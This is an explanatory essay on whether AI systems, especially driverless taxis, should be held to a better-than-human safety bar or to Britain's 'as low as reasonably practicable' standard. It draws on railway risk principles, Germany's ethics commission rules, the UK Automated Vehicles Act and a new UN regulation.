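# Should AI systems be safer than humans, or as safe as reasonably practicable?

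## The two rules and where they disagree

AI systems drive cars, read medical scans and advise people on matters where a wrong answer can injure or kill. All of them make errors, so developers, regulators and courts have to decide how safe a system must be before anyone may deploy it. There are two main rules for deciding this. The better-than-human bar allows deployment once the system causes less harm than the human alternative. The other rule, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), comes mainly from British safety law. It requires the company responsible for a risk to keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, even if the system already causes less harm than people would.

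The better-than-human bar thus compares a system with what it replaces. ALARP compares it with the safer version its maker could have built.

### Risk, residual risk and baseline

Engineers use "risk" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. They mean the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international guide for writers of safety standards. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of dying because a ship sinks.

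"Safe" then means free of unacceptable risk, a weaker condition than free of all risk. Nolte and colleagues point out that dictionaries and much of the public tend towards the stricter meaning, and they explain why automated cars cannot be held to it. Developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road, and a car cautious enough to rule out every accident would not provide the mobility that people want from it. Spouge and Skjong similarly point out that extra measures on ships usually lower the risk further, at progressively greater cost, but never eliminate it.

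ISO 26262, a standard for the electronics of road vehicles, defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures" (quoted in Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025). A residual risk that looks negligible to one driver can still cause accidents across a fleet. *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, considers a driver-assistance feature that just meets a target of one death per billion hours. If 100,000 cars each use the feature for 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one death in the fleet is nearly one in ten.

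A baseline is the level of harm with which someone compares the system. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. An automatic emergency brake sometimes fires for no reason, and the car behind may then run into it. The example divides the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions in that year, which gives the average distance human drivers cover between such collisions. The brake is acceptable if the average distance between its misfires is at least as long. This comparison is rough. Many misfires cause no collision, which makes the baseline stricter than it looks, but the brake also cannot prevent every rear-end collision that people cause, which makes the baseline more lenient.

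### What each rule requires

Let *H* be the harm that people would cause by doing a certain amount of work, and *S* the harm that the AI system causes by doing the same amount. The system meets the better-than-human standard if *S* is less than *H*.

In automated driving, this condition is usually called a positive risk balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines it as a lower risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. The balance concerns total risk. Simon Burton, then a safety director at the engineering company Bosch, recounts in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) that a German commission on the ethics of automated driving accepted slightly worse performance than a human's in some cases, provided that the overall result was better. Regulators have written similar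 rules into law. Nolte and colleagues found that both the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and the European Union's rules for driverless vehicles treat a risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. A system that exactly matched such a driver would meet that standard but would not achieve a positive risk balance, because it would not reduce harm.

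ALARP takes more steps to apply. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) describes how Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, divides risk into three regions. The upper limit is a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. If nobody can bring the risk below that limit, the operation should not go ahead. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable, and strenuous efforts to reduce it further are unlikely to be worthwhile. Between the two limits, the risk is tolerable only if it is also as low as reasonably practicable.

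That last condition is applied to one safety measure at a time. Suppose a measure would lower the harm from *S* to *S* − *d* at a cost of *c*. The duty-holder, the person or company with the legal duty, must adopt it unless *c* is grossly disproportionate to the benefit of avoiding *d*. The duty-holder then considers the next measure, and does not use *H* at any step. The International Railway Safety Council's *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017) traces the gross disproportion test to an English court judgment of 1949.

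### A fleet that beats people and could be safer

Suppose a company runs a fleet of driverless taxis that covers one billion miles a year. Human drivers would cause 12 deaths over that distance. The fleet causes 4, and the company's engineers know of a sensor upgrade that would reduce that to 3. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The fleet meets the better-than-human rule. It causes four deaths a year, compared with the 12 that people would cause, and it would still meet the rule if it caused 11.

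Applying ALARP starts with working out which risk region the fleet falls in. Take a passenger who rides alone for 5,000 miles a year and assume, pessimistically, that everyone killed is a passenger. At four deaths per billion miles, that passenger's yearly risk of death is 1 in 50,000. This is below the upper limit for the public but well above 1 in a million, so the company must consider adding the sensor, which would prevent about one death a year. The fleet passes without the sensor only if the cost of fitting it is grossly disproportionate to that benefit. Otherwise it fails, even though it saves eight lives a year compared with human driving.

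That verdict would be the same if human drivers had caused 5 deaths, or 50, instead of 12. Likewise, the price of the sensor does not affect whether the fleet meets the better-than-human bar. The two verdicts can therefore change for unrelated reasons. If a supplier cuts the price of the sensor, an unchanged fleet that satisfied ALARP last year may fail it this year. If human drivers improved until they caused only 3.5 deaths over the same distance, the same fleet would no longer meet the better-than-human bar.

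Fitting the sensor does not necessarily end the company's duty under ALARP, because at 3 deaths it would still have to look for the next worthwhile measure. For the passenger who travels 5,000 miles, the risk would become broadly acceptable only at 0.2 deaths per billion miles, or one death in five years.

Burton describes an automated car that is unusually likely to misclassify, and so to hit, people working on a highway. Most roads have no such workers, so the defect would barely affect the accident totals, but Burton doubts that a court or the public would tolerate it. Burton argues more generally that if ordinary good engineering practice could produce a car much safer than the average driver, a comparison with current accident statistics may not be enough. This is ALARP reasoning based on what competent engineers already know how to do, without putting a price on safety. Knochenhauer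 and colleagues similarly note that showing use of the best current standards and practices may be enough to demonstrate ALARP.

### A fleet that is worse than people and cannot be improved

A fleet can also satisfy ALARP but fail the better-than-human bar. Suppose a rival company's fleet causes 13 deaths over the same billion miles, one more than human drivers would. The passenger who rides 5,000 miles a year then faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 15,000, which is inside the upper limit for the public. (At 10,000 miles the passenger would be over the limit, but so would someone with a human driver.) The rival's engineers have considered every further safety measure they can find, and each would cost an enormous sum for a tiny gain, so the fleet satisfies ALARP.

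ALARP can pass a taxi that kills more people than the drivers it replaces, because ALARP governs how well a duty-holder controls an activity and largely presupposes that the activity is worth having. Radiation protection assesses the two separately. Spouge and Skjong summarise principles that the International Commission on Radiological Protection published in 1977: a practice must have a positive net benefit before it is adopted, exposures must then be as low as reasonably achievable, and no individual's dose may exceed set limits. They match ALARP to the second of these. An official who applied the net-benefit requirement to the rival fleet could still refuse it, or could allow it because it carries people who cannot drive. The better-than-human bar resembles the net-benefit requirement but is narrower, because it counts only harm.

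With an example for each, the combinations are these:

| Fleet | Deaths per billion miles (human drivers: 12) | Better-than-human bar | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fitted, nothing further practicable | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| Sensor practicable but not fitted | 4 | Pass | Fail |
| Rival fleet, nothing further practicable | 13 | Fail | Pass |
| Rival fleet, practicable measure not fitted | 13 | Fail | Fail |

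### The older argument on the railways

Railway engineers faced this choice long before driverless taxis. Knochenhauer and colleagues report that France, Germany and Britain each chose a different principle for deciding how much risk a railway may impose. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), a standard from Europe's electrotechnical standards committee, sets out all three in one annex as methods for defining acceptable risk.

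The French principle is GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good" (a variant, GAME, has "equivalent" in place of "good"). It requires a new transport system's overall risk to be no higher than that of any equivalent existing system. Because the risk is compared globally, the supplier may let one hazard grow if others shrink enough to compensate.

Germany's principle, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the rate at which people die of natural causes such as illness. That rate is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, at about 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year in well-developed countries. The principle assumes that each person is exposed to 20 technical systems at once and allows each system 5 percent of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

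British railways use ALARP. The international railway standard IEC 62278 describes its three regions in general terms but attaches no numbers to them.

MEM would be the strictest of the three for the hypothetical taxis. For a passenger who rides 5,000 miles a year, its limit of 1 in 100,000 a year equals 2 deaths per billion miles, so the fleet fails with or without the new sensor. This result doesn't depend on the record of human drivers or the price of a remedy.

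GAMAB is the closest precedent for the better-than-human bar, but an imperfect one. Burton notes that one could treat the average human driver as the existing system, or could as easily call automated driving a fundamentally new technology that replaces nothing. GAMAB can also tighten over time. Once the 4-death fleet is in service, it becomes an existing system, and the next fleet may have to match 4 deaths instead of 12. Spouge and Skjong see continuous improvement as the underlying aim, but warn that GAMAB does not guarantee it, because the result depends on which systems someone chooses to compare.

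European railways ran into that difficulty when they needed a single safety target for a common train control system. The German and French national railways each used GAMAB to calculate a target from accident statistics, and their results differed widely. They eventually accepted 2 dangerous failures per billion hours, a figure that Knochenhauer and colleagues attribute more to negotiation than to GAMAB. According to van Veen's *Is it safe enough?* (2014), European rail law has since allowed a railway to justify a risk by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly.

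Carmakers also have several rules to choose from. Betschinske and colleagues list ALARP, MEM, GAMAB and positive risk balance among the rationales that ISO 21448 offers for setting an acceptable level of risk. The choice determines what evidence a carmaker has to gather. For a positive risk balance, it analyses how much risk the system removes, and for ALARP, it assesses whether further safety measures are feasible. The company with the 4-death fleet could meet a positive risk balance criterion without estimating the cost of its sensor.

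The same principles now appear in work on other kinds of AI. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the British rule to complex models in safety-critical work, including deep neural networks. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider the most capable general-purpose systems and cite both ALARP and the "globally at least equivalent" principle as established ways of judging risk. They doubt that the harms will be easy to add up. We can compare taxi fleets by counting deaths, but a general-purpose system may make cyberattacks cheaper, discriminate against some users and erode trust, and these harms have no obvious common unit.

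## The case for a better-than-human bar

The argument for the better-than-human bar has three premises: people already do the task, and officials know how much harm those people cause; the AI system would cause less harm doing the same work; and each use of the system replaces a person doing the task. If all three hold, deploying the system reduces harm, and each year of refusal leads to more harm than deployment would. For the taxi fleet that would cause four deaths a year, the difference is eight deaths a year.

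The argument is that refusing to deploy an AI system can also harm people. If a fleet of self-driving cars would kill four people a year where human drivers kill twelve, an official who keeps the fleet off the road because of those four deaths is choosing the option that kills more people.

### Testing the premises

Officials know fairly well how much harm human drivers cause across a whole country, but less well how much they cause in the places where a fleet would operate. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety rules for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, warns that official statistics may not cover the full range of collisions and that recording problems at some police forces make local comparisons unreliable. A taxi company that starts in one city needs the local figure. Human drivers also differ from one another. Open Road Law Blog,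 which covers American motoring law, notes that in 2017 men aged 20 to 24 died in vehicle crashes at more than four times the rate of women aged 60 to 64. Some of that gap may come from how much each group travels, but a system can be safer than some drivers and more dangerous than others.

Whether the system causes less harm is hard to establish before it is in service. In *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019) argue that nobody can test for situations the testers never thought of, and that only experience on the road will reveal them. They note that each new generation of commercial jets began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already flying, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years, and they think automated cars may well follow the same path. If so, the premise that the system causes less harm is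 false in the early years and becomes true later, and anyone defending it has to argue from harm avoided over the life of the technology. Junietz and colleagues accept this. They think a stricter approval process would make commercial development impossible, and that late introduction could itself lead to deaths.

A company with a long record elsewhere is better placed to show that its vehicles are safer than human drivers. The Department for Transport cites American results in which Waymo's driverless taxis had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, though it cautions that these come from one operator outside the UK. A single crash is poor evidence either way, because it reveals almost nothing about the crash rate. Yet after a Waymo taxi and a motorbike collided in South London in June 2026, many people who saw a photograph of the scene took it as conclusive proof that autonomous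 vehicles are dangerous, according to James O'Malley's commentary on driverless taxis in Britain (2026).

The premise about replacement is the weakest of the three. A ride in a driverless taxi may replace a train journey or a walk, or it may be a trip that nobody would otherwise have made. Taxis also drive empty between passengers, and people who can work or sleep on the way may accept longer journeys.

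Suppose human drivers cause harm *h* per mile and a self-driving fleet causes *s* per mile. The fleet covers *N* miles, and a share *r* of those replaces miles people would have driven. Deployment then removes *rNh* of harm and adds *Ns*, so total harm falls only if *s* is less than *rh*.

For the 4-death fleet, *s*/*h* is one third, so deaths fall as long as more than a third of the fleet's miles replace human driving. If low fares expanded the fleet to three billion miles, of which only one billion replaced human driving, it would cause 12 deaths and prevent 12. Adding more miles that didn't replace human driving would then raise deaths, even though each taxi mile would still be three times as safe as a human-driven mile. A fleet that caused 11 deaths per billion miles would also pass the bar, but it would reduce deaths only if more than 11 of every 12 miles replaced human driving.

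The calculation leaves out any harm that the other trips would have caused and any effect the taxis have on how other people drive. One respondent to an earlier British call for evidence thought that human drivers could become more aggressive around cars that drive too cautiously.

Extra trips have value, especially to people who cannot drive, so a society might accept some additional deaths to gain them. That position is reasonable, but it weighs benefits against harms, so its defenders can no longer claim that deployment simply reduces harm. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) keeps the two matters apart, listing traffic and congestion as a separate criterion from road danger for deciding whether to consent to autonomous passenger services.

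### The option that the argument leaves out

Suppose that all three premises are true. They show that deploying the fleet is better than not deploying it. But the company has a third option, which is to deploy the fleet with the sensor upgrade:

| Option | Deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|
| Keep human drivers | 12 |
| Deploy the fleet as it is | 4 |
| Deploy the fleet with the sensor | 3 |

The argument supports choosing the second row over the first, but it gives no reason to settle for the second. The same premises favour the third row over the first even more strongly. The objection that refusal leads to deaths applies only to a regulator whose demands keep the fleet off the road, not to one who lets the taxis run and orders the company to fit the sensor within a year. Once the sensors are fitted, the taxis save nine lives a year instead of eight.

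Defenders of the bar can answer this objection only by showing that a stricter standard would itself do harm. It might, for instance, delay the launch or drive the company out of the market.

One reply is that makers can always add another safety measure. Open Road Law Blog compares the three-point seat belt in an ordinary car with the equipment of a racing driver, who wears a helmet, a fire-retardant suit and a harness with five or six anchor points. Ordinary drivers would be safer with the same equipment, but society has decided not to require it. The example shows that makers need a rule for when they may stop, but not that the rule should be a comparison with human drivers, because ALARP also lets them stop once the money, time and effort a further measure would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

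Defenders' better reply is that the bar is clear. A company can learn what it requires before spending anything on development, and every competitor faces the same requirement. In principle, an outsider can check the result by counting crashes. Under ALARP, the verdict can shift with the price of a sensor or an official's view of what is proportionate, so engineers cannot say in advance when they will have done enough, and investors may reasonably prefer a fixed target.

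This reply is strongest on planning. For checking, it depends on someone being able to state the bar as a number and on the data to test it existing when the official has to decide. British officials recently concluded that neither was possible for self-driving vehicles. A clear bar also gives a company whose fleet passes at 11 deaths no reason to get down to 4, let alone 3, so any further improvement has to come from competition, liability law or some additional duty.

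### The German Ethics Commission

The best-known official statement of the bar includes such a duty. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry executives, consumer representatives and a Catholic bishop, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Under the second, licensing an automated system is "not justifiable unless" the system can be expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The Commission called this a positive balance of risks, which is the source of the industry's term "positive risk balance".

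"Not justifiable unless" states a necessary condition for a licence, so a system that meets it may still fail other requirements. The next rule comes closer to permission, because residual risks do not count against introducing the technology if the balance is fundamentally positive. But the Commission limited this to risks that are technologically unavoidable, and a death that an available sensor would have prevented does not obviously qualify.

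Rule 5 adds the requirement that automated technology "should prevent accidents wherever this is practically possible". The Commission wanted makers to use the whole range of technical options and to keep developing them. Its examples included better sensors and brakes, warning signals for people at risk, "intelligent" roads, and confining vehicles to traffic they can handle. People who cite the Commission often leave this rule out. Open Road Law Blog, for instance, quotes the positive balance as the Commission's guide to when vehicles are safe enough and does not mention Rule 5.

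Under rule 11, manufacturers and operators must also keep improving their systems, including those already delivered, where this is technologically possible and reasonable. The Commission compared a death caused by an automated system to one caused by a faulty airbag. The death remains a wrong, but the maker is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise such risks.

The 4-death fleet would therefore satisfy the positive balance, but the company behind it would still have to answer for the sensor. The strength of the case against the company would depend on which wording applies, since "practically possible" contains no explicit allowance for cost, while "possible and reasonable" could allow for it. The Commission gave no method for weighing cost against safety, such as the gross disproportion test. Even so, a company that cites the Commission in support of a purely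 comparative bar leaves out half of the Commission's position.

The Commission also set limits on the argument from lives saved. It said that introducing automated systems might be ethically required where they could reduce harm. The same three premises would support forcing people to use them, but the Commission held that a general gain in safety could not by itself justify compulsion, because people are entitled to decline a technology. It also refused to allow one person's life to be offset against another's in an emergency. It thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this lowered the risk to every road user equally, much as a vaccination programme does. That condition concerns unavoidable crashes, but it is much stricter than a positive balance, which a fleet could achieve by protecting passengers while putting cyclists at greater risk.

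The Bundesregierung (2017), the German federal government, sent parliament an action plan on the report that August.

### The bar in British law

Britain, where ALARP comes from, has chosen a comparison with human drivers for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law on 20 May 2024, according to the law firm CMS. To gain authorisation, a vehicle has to pass a "self-driving test": its makers must intend it to travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. When judging safety, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles, and the Act gives that statement two aims:

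- Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
- Road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would be without them.

The first aim is about how well the vehicles drive. "Careful and competent" is a higher standard than average driving because, as the Department for Transport explains, the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. If careful drivers would cause 6 deaths (another invented figure) over the taxi fleet's billion miles, the 4-death fleet still meets the standard, but an 11-death fleet no longer does.

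The second aim concerns the result on the roads, which partly addresses the weakness in the premise about replacement. A fleet can drive better than careful people and still add so much traffic that more people die. That would breach the second aim if "better" road safety means fewer casualties, but not necessarily if it means fewer casualties per mile. The government's road safety target is a count, 65 percent fewer people killed or seriously injured by 2035, and if the second aim is read the same way, growth in traffic matters.

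Both aims guide the drafting of the statement. Neither is a test that an individual vehicle must pass, so much depends on how ministers turn them into principles. The department called for evidence between June and September 2025 and published a draft on 17 June 2026. Under the draft, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official rules for road users;
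2. stay under control at all times;
3. anticipate, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it will operate.

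Most of these describe good driving, but two bear directly on the choice between the rules. One, improving road safety for everyone, includes seeking to minimise risk and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, so a good overall safety record would not excuse a fleet that disproportionately endangered cyclists. "Minimise" also sounds more like ALARP than like a comparison with human drivers, but the draft does not say how much a company must spend on reducing risk. Under the other, suitability for the territory, any comparison with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

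#### Why not a higher standard?

The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. The department chose "equivalent" and described it as a minimum.

The department's summary of the 80 responses to its call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that a number of respondents found the "careful and competent" standard too low. Some thought it implied that the government accepted the current number of road deaths. Others considered it unambitious for machines that never tire and can detect more than a person can. Commenting on draft European Union rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) similarly asked for acceptance criteria above the level of safety that recent accident data show for the same area or service. It argued that automated driving should help to meet the Union's safety targets.

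The department gave three main reasons for refusing to set a higher standard. Nobody had defined a standard higher than careful and competent, and many of the behaviours respondents proposed for one also appeared in their descriptions of ordinary careful driving. A higher British standard could impose requirements beyond those in the new United Nations rules. Both problems would delay authorisation and the safety benefits the department expects from the vehicles.

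The concern about delay repeats the defenders' argument, and its strength depends on how long the delay would be. The claim that nobody can define a higher standard is less convincing. Respondents to the call for evidence suggested making vehicles ten times safer than human drivers, or requiring them to react faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a person. The department itself reports that the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a demanding standard for automated lane keeping, also called "careful and competent driver". It would define such a driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

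#### Why not a number?

Some respondents proposed a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined because Britain has no large-scale deployments, and early trials will be too small to give statistically significant results. Risk varies between types of road, and the local records have gaps. Collision figures would also be available only after deployment, so the transport secretary would not have them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

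These are sound objections to using a number when approving a vehicle. They also weaken the argument that the better-than-human bar is a rule anyone can check. If officials cannot measure whether a vehicle causes less harm than people before it goes into service, they have to approve it on some other basis. The British draft uses behaviour, because the department reasons that vehicles that drive like careful and competent people will collectively be as safe as those people.

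That step is open to doubt. A driving examiner can infer a lot from an hour with a human learner, because people who handle ordinary traffic well tend to share the same basic abilities. But an automated vehicle may drive impeccably for weeks and then fail to recognise a person in an unusual posture. The department acknowledges that automated vehicles differ from human drivers and may bring different risks. It checks the assumption later, when the transport secretary publishes a yearly assessment of whether the fleet is meeting the Act's two aims.

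Several respondents to the call for evidence wanted to move further away from the human comparison. Some wanted approval to depend on whether the developer had followed good practice in design, testing and safety engineering, with comparisons with human drivers to follow once there was enough data. This is similar to how a company can demonstrate ALARP by following the best current standards. A number of industry respondents called the comparison with human drivers unhelpful and unnecessary, and preferred to rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

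### The United Nations regulation

The same comparison now appears in international rules. A United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, a week after Britain published its draft, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, identifies the text as UN Regulation No. 185. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

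The regulation requires an automated system to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver" and to be free of unreasonable risk. When a working party approved the draft in January, Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* presented these as two conditions joined by "and". If they are separate, a system could match a careful driver and still carry a risk that a regulator considers unreasonable, perhaps because the maker ignored an easy remedy. The older UN rules on automated lane keeping measured unreasonable risk against a competent and careful driver. Under that approach, the second condition would add little to the first.

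To show that it meets the regulation, a manufacturer submits a safety case and operates an audited safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle. After launch, it must monitor and report on performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a companion text drafted alongside the regulation sets no single pass mark for performance.

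Proposed guidance on the regulation treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply the concept, taking account of national differences, and no one method would have priority. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard using different definitions of the driver, unless the approval authority prevents it. This flexibility lets one regulation cover both a motorway lorry and a city taxi, but it makes the bar less predictable than its defenders suggest.

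Britain's consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The next day the industry body ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which supports the draft and calls it a "strong and sensible foundation". The government appears not to have published a response by early December. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and the Department for Transport expects the rest of the regulatory framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

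## The case for reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

British law compares self-driving vehicles with human drivers, but for half a century it has held most other dangerous work to the standard that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator of a chemical plant or railway cannot meet that standard by showing that an older plant or railway killed more people.

### From a colliery to a general duty

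The gross disproportion test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large amount of material fell from its side and killed him. The court heard that the wall was hard fireclay with no timber or lining to support it. It gave way at a "glassy slant", a patch of slippery material that does not bind to the surrounding rock. Here, the patch was a fossilised tree. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner's only defence was to prove that this had not been reasonably practicable.

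Edwards's widow sued, and the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. If the sacrifice is so grossly disproportionate that the risk is insignificant beside it, the owner has proved the defence. Asquith added that the owner must make this calculation before the accident. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) still relies on the passage, and its guide for staff new to the subject, *ALARP "at a glance"*, gives it as the definition of "reasonably practicable".

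The judgment interpreted one rule about mines, but Parliament applied the phrase to every employer in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires employers to ensure their employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 gives employers a similar duty towards other people whom their work may put at risk, such as passengers and neighbours, and breaking either duty is a crime.

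Section 40 carries over the burden of proof from the mining law. Once the prosecution has shown that people were exposed to a risk, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 2002 the Court of Appeal held that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because an employer knows which precautions it considered and why it rejected them. If the Act's duties covered the taxi fleet that causes four deaths a year, the company would have to prove that the extra sensor was not worth fitting.

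### What the creator of a risk owes

Defenders of the duty argue on moral grounds that whoever creates a risk and profits from it owes the people exposed to it every reasonable precaution. The employer chose the activity, controls how it runs and takes the income, while workers and neighbours bear the danger, often without any say. The Robens Committee, whose 1972 report led to the 1974 Act, placed the main responsibility for reducing accidents on those who create the risks and those who work with them. According to Brightmine's *R2P2*, a commentary on HSE's approach, the committee's diagnosis still underpinned the regulator's work some thirty years later.

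On this view, the company owes the precaution to particular people. Suppose that one of the taxis kills a pedestrian whom the extra sensor would have detected, and the family asks why the car did not have it. Pointing out that the fleet kills fewer people than human drivers does not answer the question. The company needs a reason for leaving out the sensor, such as a cost out of all proportion to the deaths the sensor would prevent.

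The same thinking helps to justify the word "gross". The company pays for the sensor and other people bear the risk of going without it, so the company has a motive to overstate the cost and understate the benefit. A test weighted towards safety partly corrects for that.

The argument is weaker when the people at risk share in the benefits. Passengers gain from cheap taxis and may pay for the sensor through their fares, so a company could reasonably ask whether they would want it at that price. A pedestrian who never takes a taxi gets much less in return for the risk.

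### The three regions of risk

HSE first set out its tolerability of risk framework in 1988, for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, had recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the risks it considered tolerable. HSE revised the guidelines in 1992 and extended the framework beyond the nuclear industry in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

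"Tolerable" does not mean acceptable to everyone. HSE uses the word for a risk that society is willing to live with in return for certain benefits, provided that the risk is worth taking and someone is controlling it properly. For deaths, the boundaries are as follows:

| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
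| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually ask for more, but the legal duty still applies |

The upper limit for workers, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, is lenient. Over 40 years, it amounts to about a 1 in 25 chance of dying from the job. HSE says the limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, 1 in 21,400 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. HSE also describes all its risk thresholds as guidelines to apply with common sense. So in practice, most of the protection comes from the duty to keep reducing risks that are already well within the limits.

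Asbestos regulation is a current example. Britain limits workers' exposure to 0.1 fibres per millilitre of air, averaged over four hours. The European Union recently lowered its own limit, and HSE reviewed whether Britain should do the same. *HSE publishes asbestos control limit review* (2026), by the law firm Gordons, reports that the review found no clear evidence that a lower limit would reduce exposure or improve health. According to the trade site HSE Network (2026), ALARP already underlies the British limits and pushes employers to cut exposure at its source, while the European approach relies more on masks and other breathing equipment.

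#### Below 1 in a million

The duty to reduce risk still applies below the bottom boundary. HSE regards risks in this lowest region as insignificant and adequately controlled, and compares a risk of 1 in a million with the background risk of death from all causes, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. It does not usually ask for further action there unless a reasonably practicable measure is available, and duty-holders must take any such measure. If the taxi fleet became safe enough to reach this region, the company would still have to make a cheap and effective repair.

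Averages can also hide people at much higher risk. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is below the boundary. But some landlords endangered their tenants by skipping simple safety checks on heating systems, and HSE took enforcement action where appropriate.

HSE has not always described the lowest region in the same way. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors of chemical works and other major-hazard sites. It assumed that if an operator followed good practice, further measures in this region were not reasonably practicable, though the operator should at least consider obvious and cheap ones. An operator reading that guidance could easily have treated 1 in a million as the point at which to stop reducing risk.

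#### Accidents that kill many people

A plant that poses a small risk to each of its neighbours could still kill hundreds of them at once. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, under which the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Over 50 years, a site at that limit would have about a 1 in 100 chance of such an accident.

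The figure comes from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Studies of the installations went before Parliament, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE based its criterion on that judgement but warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It would also fit a taxi fleet poorly, because a faulty software update might kill 50 people in one day but in 50 separate crashes.

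#### Why the framework combines several tests

HSE designed the framework to combine three ways of regulating risk, each of which works badly alone. The first gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually by setting a maximum risk. Used by itself, it tends to make regulators plan for unrealistic worst cases. The second compares the costs and benefits of each measure but sets no limit on the risk one person may face. The third requires the best available technology whatever the circumstances. HSE objects that this would force furniture makers to install the clean-room equipment used in medicines factories.

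The framework bases its upper limit on the right to protection, and below that limit it relies mainly on weighing costs and benefits. Expectations about technology apply in all three regions, mostly through recognised good practice.

### How to judge whether a risk is ALARP

An ALARP judgement starts with identifying the hazards, meaning anything that could cause harm. HSE limits these hazards to reasonably foreseeable events. The owner of a sound building need not plan for its sudden collapse, but a demolition contractor must. Even unlikely causes count where the consequences could be extreme, so a major chemical site should consider a severe earthquake.

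The duty-holder then works out who might be hurt and how badly. HSE usually assesses the risk to hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to the hazard. Otherwise an employer could make a dangerous job look safe by replacing workers every few weeks, so that nobody faced the danger for long. The taxi passenger who rides 5,000 miles a year is one such hypothetical person. A full assessment would add others, including a cyclist and the highway worker whom Burton feared an automated car might fail to recognise.

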